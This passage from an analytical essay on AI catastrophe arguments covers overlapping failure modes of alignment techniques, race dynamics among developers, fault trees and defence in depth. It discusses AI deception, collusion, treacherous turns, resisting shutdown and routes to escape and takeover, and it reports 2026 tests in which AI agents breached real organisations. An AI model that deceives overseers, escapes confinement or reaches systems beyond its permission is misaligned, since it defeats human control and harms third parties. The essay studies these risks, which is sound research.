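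The two techniques may also be incompatible. Dung and Mai regard RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability methods such as representation engineering as largely compatible with one another. All of them fit the usual way of building a language model, in which the model gets most of its abilities from a huge body of data and later training adjusts how it uses them. Scientist AI needs a new architecture and kind of training. Dung and Mai think it could conceivably be combined with the usual methods, but say that finding out would take substantial empirical research. Researchers might be able to use representation engineering on Scientist AI, since it would still be a neural network, but the table contains no evidence that they could.

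One way around this is to keep the techniques in separate systems, with a Scientist AI checking the actions of a conventional AI that pursues goals. Scientist AI holds up under deception because it has no goals that deceiving anyone would serve. That reason wouldn't cover the whole arrangement, since the conventional AI could try to deceive its checker in pursuit of its own goals. Dung and Mai also leave open whether the two systems might collude.

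Another way is to hold a technique in reserve. If AIs trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a method designed to prevent that. Techniques that cannot be used together might still be useful in sequence, if developers notice the problem in time and are willing to switch.

### Conditions that occur together

The third reason for doubt is that the columns of this table are conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability, and several can be true at once. This makes the table less reassuring than the toy case, where a safeguard that stops route A still stops it if somebody tries route C on the same day. In the table, if one condition disables one technique and a second condition disables the other, both techniques fail when the conditions coincide, even though one technique still works under each condition alone.

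For example, deceptive tendencies might emerge early while developers are also unwilling to pay for safety. Early deception could defeat representation engineering, and developers would not have built Scientist AI. Either condition alone would leave one of these safeguards in place, but together they could remove both. A full check would have to cover pairs of columns, then larger groups.

The sharp left turn, which Soares feared, is a jump in capability during which alignment fails to carry over, so it combines the table's capability and generalization columns. Representation engineering and iterated amplification hold under capability but have gaps under generalization. Scientist AI holds under generalization, but its entry under capability is unclear, and the paper's text describes that as a failure mode. So none of the seven techniques clearly holds under both, although at least one technique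 holds in each column.

### What the authors conclude

Dung and Mai find that the cheap techniques already in use (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization) share almost all of their failure modes. The three differ in the table only under collusion, so adding the other two to RLHF closes none of its gaps. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk, and they attribute the overlap to a shared training process and a shared assumption that judging work is easier than doing it.

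For further research, they recommend combining debate with representation engineering, which they say prevents almost all the failure modes. In the table, this combination leaves one gap, under generalization. It avoids the known expense of Scientist AI, but they consider the cost of debate uncertain. The exchanges are long and a human has to judge them, though AI judges or small amounts of debate training might make it cheaper. Whether debate works in practice is also uncertain. To their knowledge, nobody has built it into a highly capable general system, and it assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas the usual method separates them. They therefore call for more work on fitting debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering added on top.

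The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, highly uncertain and open to revision by experiment. It covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes. The seven failure modes are ones likely to affect many kinds of technique, so a technique marked "holds" in every column could still be unsafe. Debate, for instance, also depends on its being easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. That condition is specific to debate, so it has no column. The techniques that differ most from current practice may also look better than they are, because their faults have had little chance to show. Nobody has trained a leading model by iterated amplification, for example.

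The table also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and governance controls, because Dung and Mai limited it to methods that make a system safe through its training or design. They think the omitted safeguards are promising parts of defense in depth because they are so different. So even if all seven techniques shared a gap, other known safeguards might not.

Press coverage went further than the paper. The online magazine Foom reported that AI companies claim to use defense in depth but rely on safety methods that all tend to fail at the same time in certain foreseeable situations. This fairly describes much of the overlap between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, but it is less accurate for everything a company does, because the table contains no monitoring or testing. Dung told the magazine that there had been little systematic thinking about what defense in depth means for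 AI.

A LessWrong commenter on the article argued that studying how failures correlate does not help with powerful AI, because an intelligent adversary can make normally uncorrelated failures coincide. The article's writer accepted this as a valid criticism. It is a good reason to distrust any check that takes conditions one at a time, since a hostile system could deliberately combine deception with collusion. But it does not justify ignoring the overlap between techniques. An adversary can exploit only the weaknesses that the safeguards have, and one weakness common to all of them is easier to exploit than several that it must bring about together. Some of the conditions, such as whether developers are willing to pay for safety, are also largely outside the AI's control.

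## Whether one unsafe developer is enough

A safeguard does not protect a developer who refuses to adopt it, or anyone else whom that developer's system could harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy make this point at the end of their account of how AGIs might hurt people, and remark that it is often forgotten. A proposal that makes some AGIs safe also needs a way to ensure that most AGIs, or perhaps nearly all, are either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm.

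This is why confinement, Oracle AI and value learning all have problems in the same column of the coverage table. Each makes only one system safer, so even if one team perfects it, a second team that uses something else is as dangerous as before. Sotala and Yampolskiy say this about confinement and Oracle AI. They don't say it about value learning, but it follows from their requirement, except in versions where the first value learner goes on to control what others build.

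The remaining risk is an adoption gap, and closing it takes different work from closing a coverage gap. Stronger confinement might narrow a coverage gap by holding a cleverer AGI. Making confinement cheaper or compulsory would narrow the adoption gap, because more teams would use it. The two aims can conflict, since fewer teams may use a stronger safeguard if it costs more.

Step 3 of the argument, that one developer's unsafe AGI can be enough, is a stronger claim than Sotala and Yampolskiy make. Their requirement of "most" or "nearly all" allows a few unsafe AGIs. The second half of that requirement, about preventing harm, also makes the other developers very important, because a careless team's AGI causes no catastrophe if somebody can contain it. Sotala and Yampolskiy come closest to step 3 when they warn that one uncooperative nation *might* cause a catastrophe.

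### Local and global safeguards

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a safeguard local if it affects only one AI and global if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They count most of the proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as local. A local safeguard can become global if it spreads to every other system, for example through an international agreement or because the first AI has the safeguard and becomes the only power in the world.

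They sort the global solutions into four groups, none of them easy: no AI, one AI, many AIs that police each other, and humans who become part of the AI. A ban would need an agency with the right to inspect laboratories and use force against them, which they regard as effectively a world government. They expect little support for this unless a spectacular accident happens first. Governments could instead restrict something that AI requires, such as chips. The world had only about 200 chip factories when they wrote, but the existing computers might already have been enough for AI.

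The "one AI" route has a worse problem because it could start a war. Suppose an American team builds a perfectly safe superintelligence and asks it to prevent all others. It would have to stop a Chinese project, which China could treat as an act of war. A government that learned of the plan beforehand would have a reason to strike first. The disaster would then come from trying to extend a working local safeguard to the whole world. The AGI Nanny has a similar difficulty, since Turchin and colleagues think building one may require a united world government.

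They also suggest selling any proven method of controlling an AI's goals. Developers want AIs that do what they are told, so the method should find buyers, and a product with customer support would probably reach more developers than a published paper. But a buyer could use the method to give an AI a selfish and dangerous goal. Another idea is to sell safe AIs of limited ability so cheaply that few people have reason to build their own.

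### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose n developers each build an AGI, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it. If their failures are independent, all n avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per developer | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
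| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40 percent. To keep that under 1 percent, each developer would have to cut its own chance fiftyfold, to about 0.1 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that developers fail independently. If all ten always fail together, the chance that at least one fails is 5 percent, the same as for one developer. If there is a 4 percent chance of a flaw that ruins all ten projects, plus a separate 1 percent chance of failure for each, every developer still has a risk of about 5 percent, but the chance that at least one fails is about 13 percent.

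For the same p, catastrophe is therefore less likely if developers tend to fail together than if they fail independently, because a single failure is enough to cause it. Dependence has the opposite effect on two burglar alarms, since a burglar goes undetected only if both fail.

The risk p will also differ between developers. If nine developers have a risk of 0.1 percent and the tenth has a risk of 20 percent, the total risk is 20.7 percent. Making the nine perfectly safe would lower it only to 20 percent. This is the strongest argument for worrying about the least careful developer, and it doesn't depend on having many developers.

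### What n should count

The number of AI companies is far too large a value for n. Turchin and colleagues cite a commercial tracker that listed 957, most of which were not trying to build AGI. They estimate that there were around 100 AI teams, give or take a factor of ten, and that about ten large companies did most of the research. If each developer carries an independent 5 percent risk, the combined risk is about 40 percent for ten developers and 99 percent for a hundred.

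In the formula, n should be the number of separate chances to build a system that could cause a catastrophe. A company that builds five such systems, each with new risks, has five chances. Ten companies that copy one design have fewer than ten independent chances. The count includes everyone who can dangerously modify a published model and anyone who steals a private one. It stops growing once a safe system or a government can prevent further attempts. If that happens soon after the first AGI, n may be very small.

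### What the premise needs

One unsafe developer is enough only if three things are true at once:

- The unsafe system is strong enough to do harm on a global scale.
- No stronger safe system, or group of systems, restrains it in time.
- No authority is able to stop the project.

The first condition excludes most careless developers today, but it may not require a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGIs could be dangerous without being much smarter than people, because they could copy themselves quickly and might coordinate better than humans.

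The third depends partly on whether anyone would notice the project. An AGI project may be harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme, but Sotala and Yampolskiy add that advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might reveal. They also describe Carl Shulman's suggestion that machines could serve as treaty inspectors, with full access to a country's secrets but restricted to reporting violations.

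In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discusses how governments might require the most advanced chips to run only code approved by a jointly chosen authority. This might be possible because few companies take part in making those chips. It would fail if somebody found a way to train an AGI with far less computing power. It would also fail if a finished model leaked, because adapting a model costs little and doesn't need the best chips.

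### Why careful developers may become careless

The formula holds p fixed as n grows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to expect p to rise. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

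Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. With enmity e, winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, this is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls by half, the probability drops to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

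The race is usually more dangerous when the teams know more. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and with μ and e again equal to 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

Adding teams does not always add risk, though. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If enmity is 0.5 and capability matters a great deal (μ = 6), the paper's formula gives a risk of 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge would be more useful than dividing them, because dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

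Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out everything that happens after the first AI, so an unsafe developer can cause a disaster only by winning the race. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by contrast, gives every developer a chance of causing one. The model contributes to step 3 mainly by showing how rivals can make a developer less careful even when it would prefer to be safe.

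The number of developers can also matter when nobody is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could take a step that affects the rest. They show that if each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is optimal. Whoever underestimates the harm most is the most likely to act. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the winner's curse, a similar problem in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

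Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each release the same unsafe system, even if the other nine correctly judged it unsafe. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even they concede the historical record does not support the principle. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule, since a group can also be wrong to hold back. It has less force when a step could kill millions of people, because a history of mostly survivable mistakes is a poor guide to a mistake that might not be survivable.

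### Whether safe systems could protect everyone else

The main reply to step 3 is that the second condition will fail because safe AGIs will be stronger or more numerous than unsafe ones and will stop them. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss two versions. J. Storrs Hall expects AGIs with good morals to keep the others in check, and Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt propose a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that police one another. Turchin and colleagues compare such a network to an immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. The network would have more total intelligence than any one rogue member, at least for a while.

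Safe systems could greatly reduce the risk by policing unsafe ones. If they stop nine out of ten unsafe systems before these can do serious damage, each developer's risk falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the total risk for ten developers falls from 40 percent to about 5 percent.

But AGIs that police each other must be safe themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that mutual policing protects against one AGI that goes wrong, but not if most of the AGIs share a flaw. The AGIs might even unite against humans. So this safeguard works only if someone solves the problem of giving AGIs good goals and developers apply the solution widely before a dangerous system appears.

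Bengio argues that good AIs might lose to bad ones even if they were stronger and more numerous. He has heard people argue that if everyone had an AGI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He doubts that a good owner guarantees a good AGI, but his more important point is that an attacker has the advantage of choosing the weapon. A rogue AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, and people would be dying while the defenders looked for a cure. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity also wouldn't have to fear, as human attackers do, that the disease would spread back to its own side.

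So step 3 depends on which weapons exist. One unsafe developer is probably not enough if the best systems are safe and defenders can detect and counter an attack in time. But if a single attack can do global damage before anyone responds, one may be enough even when all the stronger systems are safe. Vaccines, disease monitoring and secure computer networks would therefore weaken the premise without making any AI safer.

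### Developers and rules in 2026

A lead gives careful developers time to prepare such defenses. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the company Artificial Analysis gave the leading model in September 2026 a score of 58 on its index, which combines many tests of AI models. That model is closed, meaning its developer, Anthropic, doesn't release its trained parameters, or weights. The best score for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, was 46.3, Xiaomi's own claim for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The gap of about 12 points doesn't translate directly into months of lead, and general ability is only a rough guide to which systems could do global harm.

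Publishing a model is hard to undo. Bengio points out that a developer cannot repair a released model when somebody discovers a new weakness, and that further training by others may bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI has more control over GPT-6 Astra, its closed flagship model. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities in cyberattack and defense. Xiaomi cannot restrict access in this way to a model that people already have on their own computers.

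Developers of closed models differ too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This policy resembles the race model with full information, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work within the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat (2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch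 Over Safety Concerns*.

The rules were equally uneven. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). Xiaomi did not sign. New York's binding law for developers of the most advanced models takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Neither New York nor the European Union can bind every developer in the world.

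A treaty might prevent unsafe development if enough governments joined it. Bengio thinks one could succeed if governments saw a common interest in avoiding extinction and could verify each other's compliance. In the longer term, every country would need to join. He expects poorer countries to sign only if the treaty shares the benefits of AI and forbids using AI to dominate them.

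## Whether one failure is enough

According to step 4 of the argument, one failure of a safeguard can be enough for a catastrophe, because humanity may not get a second attempt. "Failure" can refer to three different events here:

- A safeguard fails, as when an AI gets out of the environment in which its developers confined it.
- Harm results, such as damage to a company's computers or the deaths of some people.
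- The harm becomes global and irreversible.

Each event makes the next one possible but not certain. Suppose a safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing, a failure has a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm, and serious harm has a 10 percent chance of becoming global and irreversible. The chance that all of this happens is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent. If every failure led to irreversible global harm, the chance would be 50 percent. Anyone who defends step 4 therefore has to explain why an AGI failure would be so likely to cause harm of that kind.

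Harm can also be global without being irreversible. After a catastrophe that killed fifty million people, the survivors could still change how they build AI. Only extinction or a permanent loss of control would rule out another attempt, so the reason given in step 4 applies only to the worst catastrophes.

### The case that one failure suffices

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compare safety mechanisms for AGI with ordinary computer security. When computer security fails, somebody loses money or privacy, or occasionally their life, and the defenders get another chance. The failure is often partial, and thieves may get only a small amount of data. They think failures of narrow AI are about as serious. With a superintelligence, they argue, developers either have control or they don't, and nobody can learn from a failure in which everyone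 loses everything. They therefore think AI safety has to prevent every successful attack, rather than just reduce the number as cybersecurity aims to do.

They also believe that zero is unachievable. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" holds that every security system will eventually fail. Together these claims imply that people who keep running a superintelligence will eventually suffer a disaster. But the theorem has no proof, only a long list of picked locks, prison escapes and hacked networks. Whether it holds also depends on how the risk changes over time. A safeguard with a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 63 percent chance of failing within a century and will almost certainly fail within a thousand years. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance of failure never reaches 2 percent.

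One entry in their timeline of AI failures shows that a dangerous failure need not cause a disaster. In 1983 an early warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack, but no nuclear war followed. Their comparison between AGIs and humans also fits poorly with the claim that safety is all or nothing. They write that education, law and punishment have never made people completely safe, and that the best anyone can hope for is to reduce dangerous tendencies to a level that society can survive. Society has survived so far, so to show that AGI is different, the argument also needs the premise that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any person.

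In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers have to give an AGI acceptable goals on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, because they will survive those failures. He thinks researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, and he attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries.

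Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't demanding perfection. He worries that experience with weaker systems will prepare developers poorly, because some problems may appear only at higher levels of intelligence, or may return after developers seem to have fixed them. For example, an AI cannot successfully pretend to share its developers' goals until it can deceive them. He reasons that if this problem is about halfway through the sequence in which problems appear, around half of them will first appear after it. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

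How much this matters depends on how abruptly systems become dangerous. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, what developers learn from one is more likely to apply to the next. Yudkowsky expects a drastic change instead, because a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks.

Even if he is right, having only one attempt doesn't mean that any single failure during it would be fatal. A parachutist can't repeat a landing that goes wrong, but carries a reserve parachute in case the main one fails. Similarly, the first critical attempt could succeed despite a failed safeguard if another safeguard prevented disaster.

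### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to some outcome. The outcome goes at the top, and its possible causes branch below. An AND gate means all the causes below it have to occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. For example, a parachutist falls to the ground if the main parachute AND the reserve fail. The main parachute fails if somebody packed it badly OR its lines tangle.

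*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers use these trees to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the outcome. Bad packing alone is not a cut set for the parachutist, but bad packing with a failed reserve is. In these terms, step 4 is the claim that at least one minimal cut set for AGI catastrophe contains only one failure.

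Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017) presents a fault tree for one kind of route, in which humans create a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is much more intelligent than they are. The AI then becomes powerful enough to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. The tree has an AND gate at the top, so the catastrophe occurs only if all six conditions beneath it are met. The model also includes five interventions, drawn largely from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and links them to the conditions they might affect.

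| Condition for catastrophe | Interventions linked to it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | |
| Humans create a seed AI | review boards |
| Containment fails | review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | |

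A blank cell does not mean that nothing would help, since Barrett and Baum chose the links only as illustrations.

One failure is not enough in this tree, because a catastrophe requires an AI to both have unsafe goals and escape containment. Fully preventing either failure would close this route for a given AI, although another developer's AI might still take it.

Step 4 becomes true only if the other conditions hold. Suppose that superintelligence is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, AIs do not improve their own goals, and, as Bostrom argues, nothing could deter a superintelligence with such an advantage. Catastrophe then requires both containment and the attempts to make the AI's goals safe to fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an apparent consensus that containment is useless against a superintelligence. If that is right, safe goals are the only protection left, and a single failure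 to provide them is enough for catastrophe.

### Where one failure matters inside the tree

The branch for creating a seed AI has several alternatives. Developers might design a new kind of system or emulate a whole human brain. Emulation would require them to scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation, and failure at any of these stages would stop it. Review boards could halt dangerous projects of each kind, but stopping one kind would leave the others open.

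Containment has two stages, limits on self-improvement and measures to hold an AI that has become superintelligent. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either stage fails, but then explain that the AI has to both become superintelligent and escape, which means both stages must fail. If each stage independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, containment fails 75 percent of the time on the first reading and 25 percent on the second. The second reading makes more sense, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent cannot use superintelligence to dominate the world.

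Within each stage, one failure can be enough. The limits on self-improvement fail if either a fast or a slow takeoff gets past them, whether through more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Human enhancement would help mainly in a slow takeoff, when enhanced people might keep up. Containment measures for a superintelligence fail if developers never install them or if the AI escapes. Review boards could require developers to install them, while confinement and enforcement by other AIs are meant to prevent escape.

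The branch for safe goals has the most places where a single mistake matters. Developers might prove mathematically that an AI's goals are safe before launch, train it towards safe goals as it improves, or try something else. Any of these attempts fails if nobody carries it out, its theory is wrong, its implementation has an error, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these five failures can happen before or during takeoff, so the three kinds of attempt give thirty places where safety research might help. A single coding error can ruin an attempt, but it leads to catastrophe only if the other conditions also hold.

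Barrett and Baum do not know which combination of measures would keep an AI's goals safe. Before takeoff, developers might give the AI safe goals, make its goals stable, leave it open to later training, or take some other measure. One measure might be enough, since people could later correct the goals of an AI that was open to training. But all four might be necessary, since safe goals are no use if they change during self-improvement. Their model has gates labelled "AND/OR?" to represent this uncertainty.

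The risk can depend heavily on whether any one of the four measures is enough or all four are necessary. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of working, independently of the others. If any one is enough, protection fails only if all four fail, and the chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If all four are necessary, protection fails if at least one fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent.

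### What the follow-up calculated

Barrett and Baum's first model has no probabilities. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added probabilities to compare the views of Bostrom and Goertzel. They estimated these from the two men's writings and did not ask either man for numbers.

| Condition | Estimate from Bostrom's position | Estimate from Goertzel's position |
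|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| Humans fail to make the AI's goals safe | 90% | 40% |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% |
| Resulting chance of catastrophe | 51% | 10% |

Baum and colleagues got about 25 percent when they weighted the two positions by how plausible they found each argument, and about 26 percent when they weighted them equally. All four results assume that the other three conditions are certain to hold, including the creation of a seed AI, which Baum and colleagues consider far from guaranteed. They say 25 percent is probably an overestimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and offer the figures mainly as illustrations.

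On the table's estimates, a single failure of containment would usually lead to catastrophe on Bostrom's view but not on Goertzel's. If containment fails, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, on the estimates from Bostrom's position, and 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, on those from Goertzel's.

Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about whether developers will get useful warnings. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because humans could still shut it down, then takes over once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks an AI with bad values would reveal them before it learned to deceive people, because sustained deception is difficult. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, developers will see survivable failures before Yudkowsky's first critical attempt, and they may have time to correct them.

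Baum and colleagues gave the sordid stumble a weight of 90 percent, partly because the AIs of the time could learn complex tasks such as recognising faces but were nowhere near able to outwit humans with elaborate lies. That comparison predates today's language models, so it is now weak support for such a high weight.

They also point out that strict confinement makes escape less likely but may prevent an AI from learning human values through contact with people. On the estimates from Goertzel's position, halving the chance that containment fails from 50 to 25 percent would not help if it doubled the chance of unsafe goals from 40 to 80 percent.

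### Response and resilience

Even after prevention fails, people may be able to limit the damage. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish three defences. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps it from killing everyone. They conclude that extinction is most likely to come from risks against which all three defences are weak, and that it is usually best to invest significantly in each.

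If prevention, response and resilience each have a 10 percent chance of failing after the previous defence has failed, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. This is a strong reply to the claim that one failure is enough for extinction, but a weaker one for catastrophes in general. Resilience might save the rest of humanity only after tens of millions of people had died, which would already count as a catastrophe under the threshold of ten million deaths.

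An AI that resists correction might hide its behaviour, copy itself or interfere with the response, whereas an asteroid does not change course when people prepare for it. An AI making a treacherous turn would wait until it expected to win. If it acted only when response and resilience were almost certain to fail, the chance of extinction in the example would rise from 0.1 percent to nearly 10 percent.

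Touzet and colleagues illustrate a "bow-tie" analysis, which places the causes of a critical event on one side and its consequences on the other, with the example of humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Measures to prevent this include limits on computing power and deliberate attempts to expose abnormal behaviour. Measures to limit the consequences include internationally coordinated shutdowns, human oversight and prepared plans for responding to incidents.

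Human oversight is a doubtful protection once people have lost effective control. A coordinated shutdown might still work if the AI depended on computers that people could find and switch off, and vaccines and food reserves could save lives. The argument for relying on response and resilience is therefore convincing when an AI can do great damage but is weaker than the people and machines trying to stop it, but it largely fails when the AI is already powerful enough to defeat any response.

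### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems on several occasions. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models during tests. Models from Meta and Google also reached outside systems, in both cases during tests by the same contractor, so these two cases may reflect one weakness in the contractor's testing rather than a separate weakness at each company.

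These incidents included failures of safeguards and some harm, but none that was global or irreversible. They can be taken as evidence that one failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Organisations discovered the breaches, and developers had the chance to change their practices. Anthropic, for example, halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

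The other reading is that the systems were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. None was a superintelligence or had anything like the power to dominate the world, so the incidents did not meet the conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree. The incidents also fit Yudkowsky's account, since he expects people to survive the failures of systems below the dangerous level. Survival so far is about equally likely whether he is right or wrong about systems above that level, so it is little evidence for or against his claim.

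*Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) cites research on how people judge near misses. People tend to lower their estimate of future risk when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and to raise it when they think of it as a disaster that almost happened. Neither description fits the 2026 incidents well if the systems were incapable of catastrophe.

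The incidents are better evidence of how quickly people respond. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That delay was survivable with these agents, but it might not be with a system that could do irreversible damage within a week.

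## From many open routes to the claim that catastrophe is overdetermined

Even if a single failure rarely ends in catastrophe, catastrophe could be overdetermined, meaning that so many routes are open that blocking any one would leave it likely. But a long list of routes does not by itself make the total risk high. If a thousand routes each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk would be at most 0.1 percent.

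Sotala and Soares both describe the risk as disjunctive. Sotala means that many routes to catastrophe are possible, while Soares means that so much has to go right that disaster is more than 90 percent likely.

### Sotala's possible routes

After listing ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage, Sotala asked in a second post from April 2016 how an AI that its developers meant to confine could come to act on its own. It might escape, or its owners might release it on purpose because they want to keep up with competitors, consider confinement unethical, or believe, perhaps wrongly, that it is safe. Someone dying or losing a war might release an AGI they knew to be dangerous, which could be rational if they cared mainly about their own survival and had no better hope. Or the AI might stay confined and take charge anyway as people got used to following its advice, partly because an official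 who follows a trusted system's recommendations is hard to blame if things go wrong.

Sotala concludes that confinement would not be sufficient even if people knew that it worked. This is convincing, because most of these possibilities don't involve confinement failing. His best evidence concerns release for profit. Algorithmic trading can be dangerous, as when a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, and he infers from it that some companies will hand control to AI despite the danger if the profits are large enough. But a released AI still needs harmful goals and the power to act on them, so the post adds ways through only one stage of a route to catastrophe.

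In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) also varied the other stages. His online summary of the chapter, from February 2018, distinguishes a "decisive" advantage, enough to dominate the world completely, from a "major" one, enough to cause a catastrophe. He lists nine sources of an AI's power, including an intelligence explosion, a gradual handover of society's work, and skill in one dangerous field such as biological warfare. He also lists nine ways for it to become free to act, and allows for one AI or many.

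Picking one entry from each list gives 2 × 9 × 9 × 2, or 324 combinations. That number is almost useless as a measure of danger, partly because the entries overlap. An AI might, for example, escape through a technical flaw with help from people it had manipulated. Each combination also requires several things to happen together, and every added detail makes it less likely. Sotala agrees with critics that the classic story of a single AI escaping and taking over the world has many burdensome details, but he replies that other stories don't need them. In one of his examples, companies and governments gradually hand over their decisions to many AIs because it is profitable, and no AI has to escape or suddenly become superintelligent.

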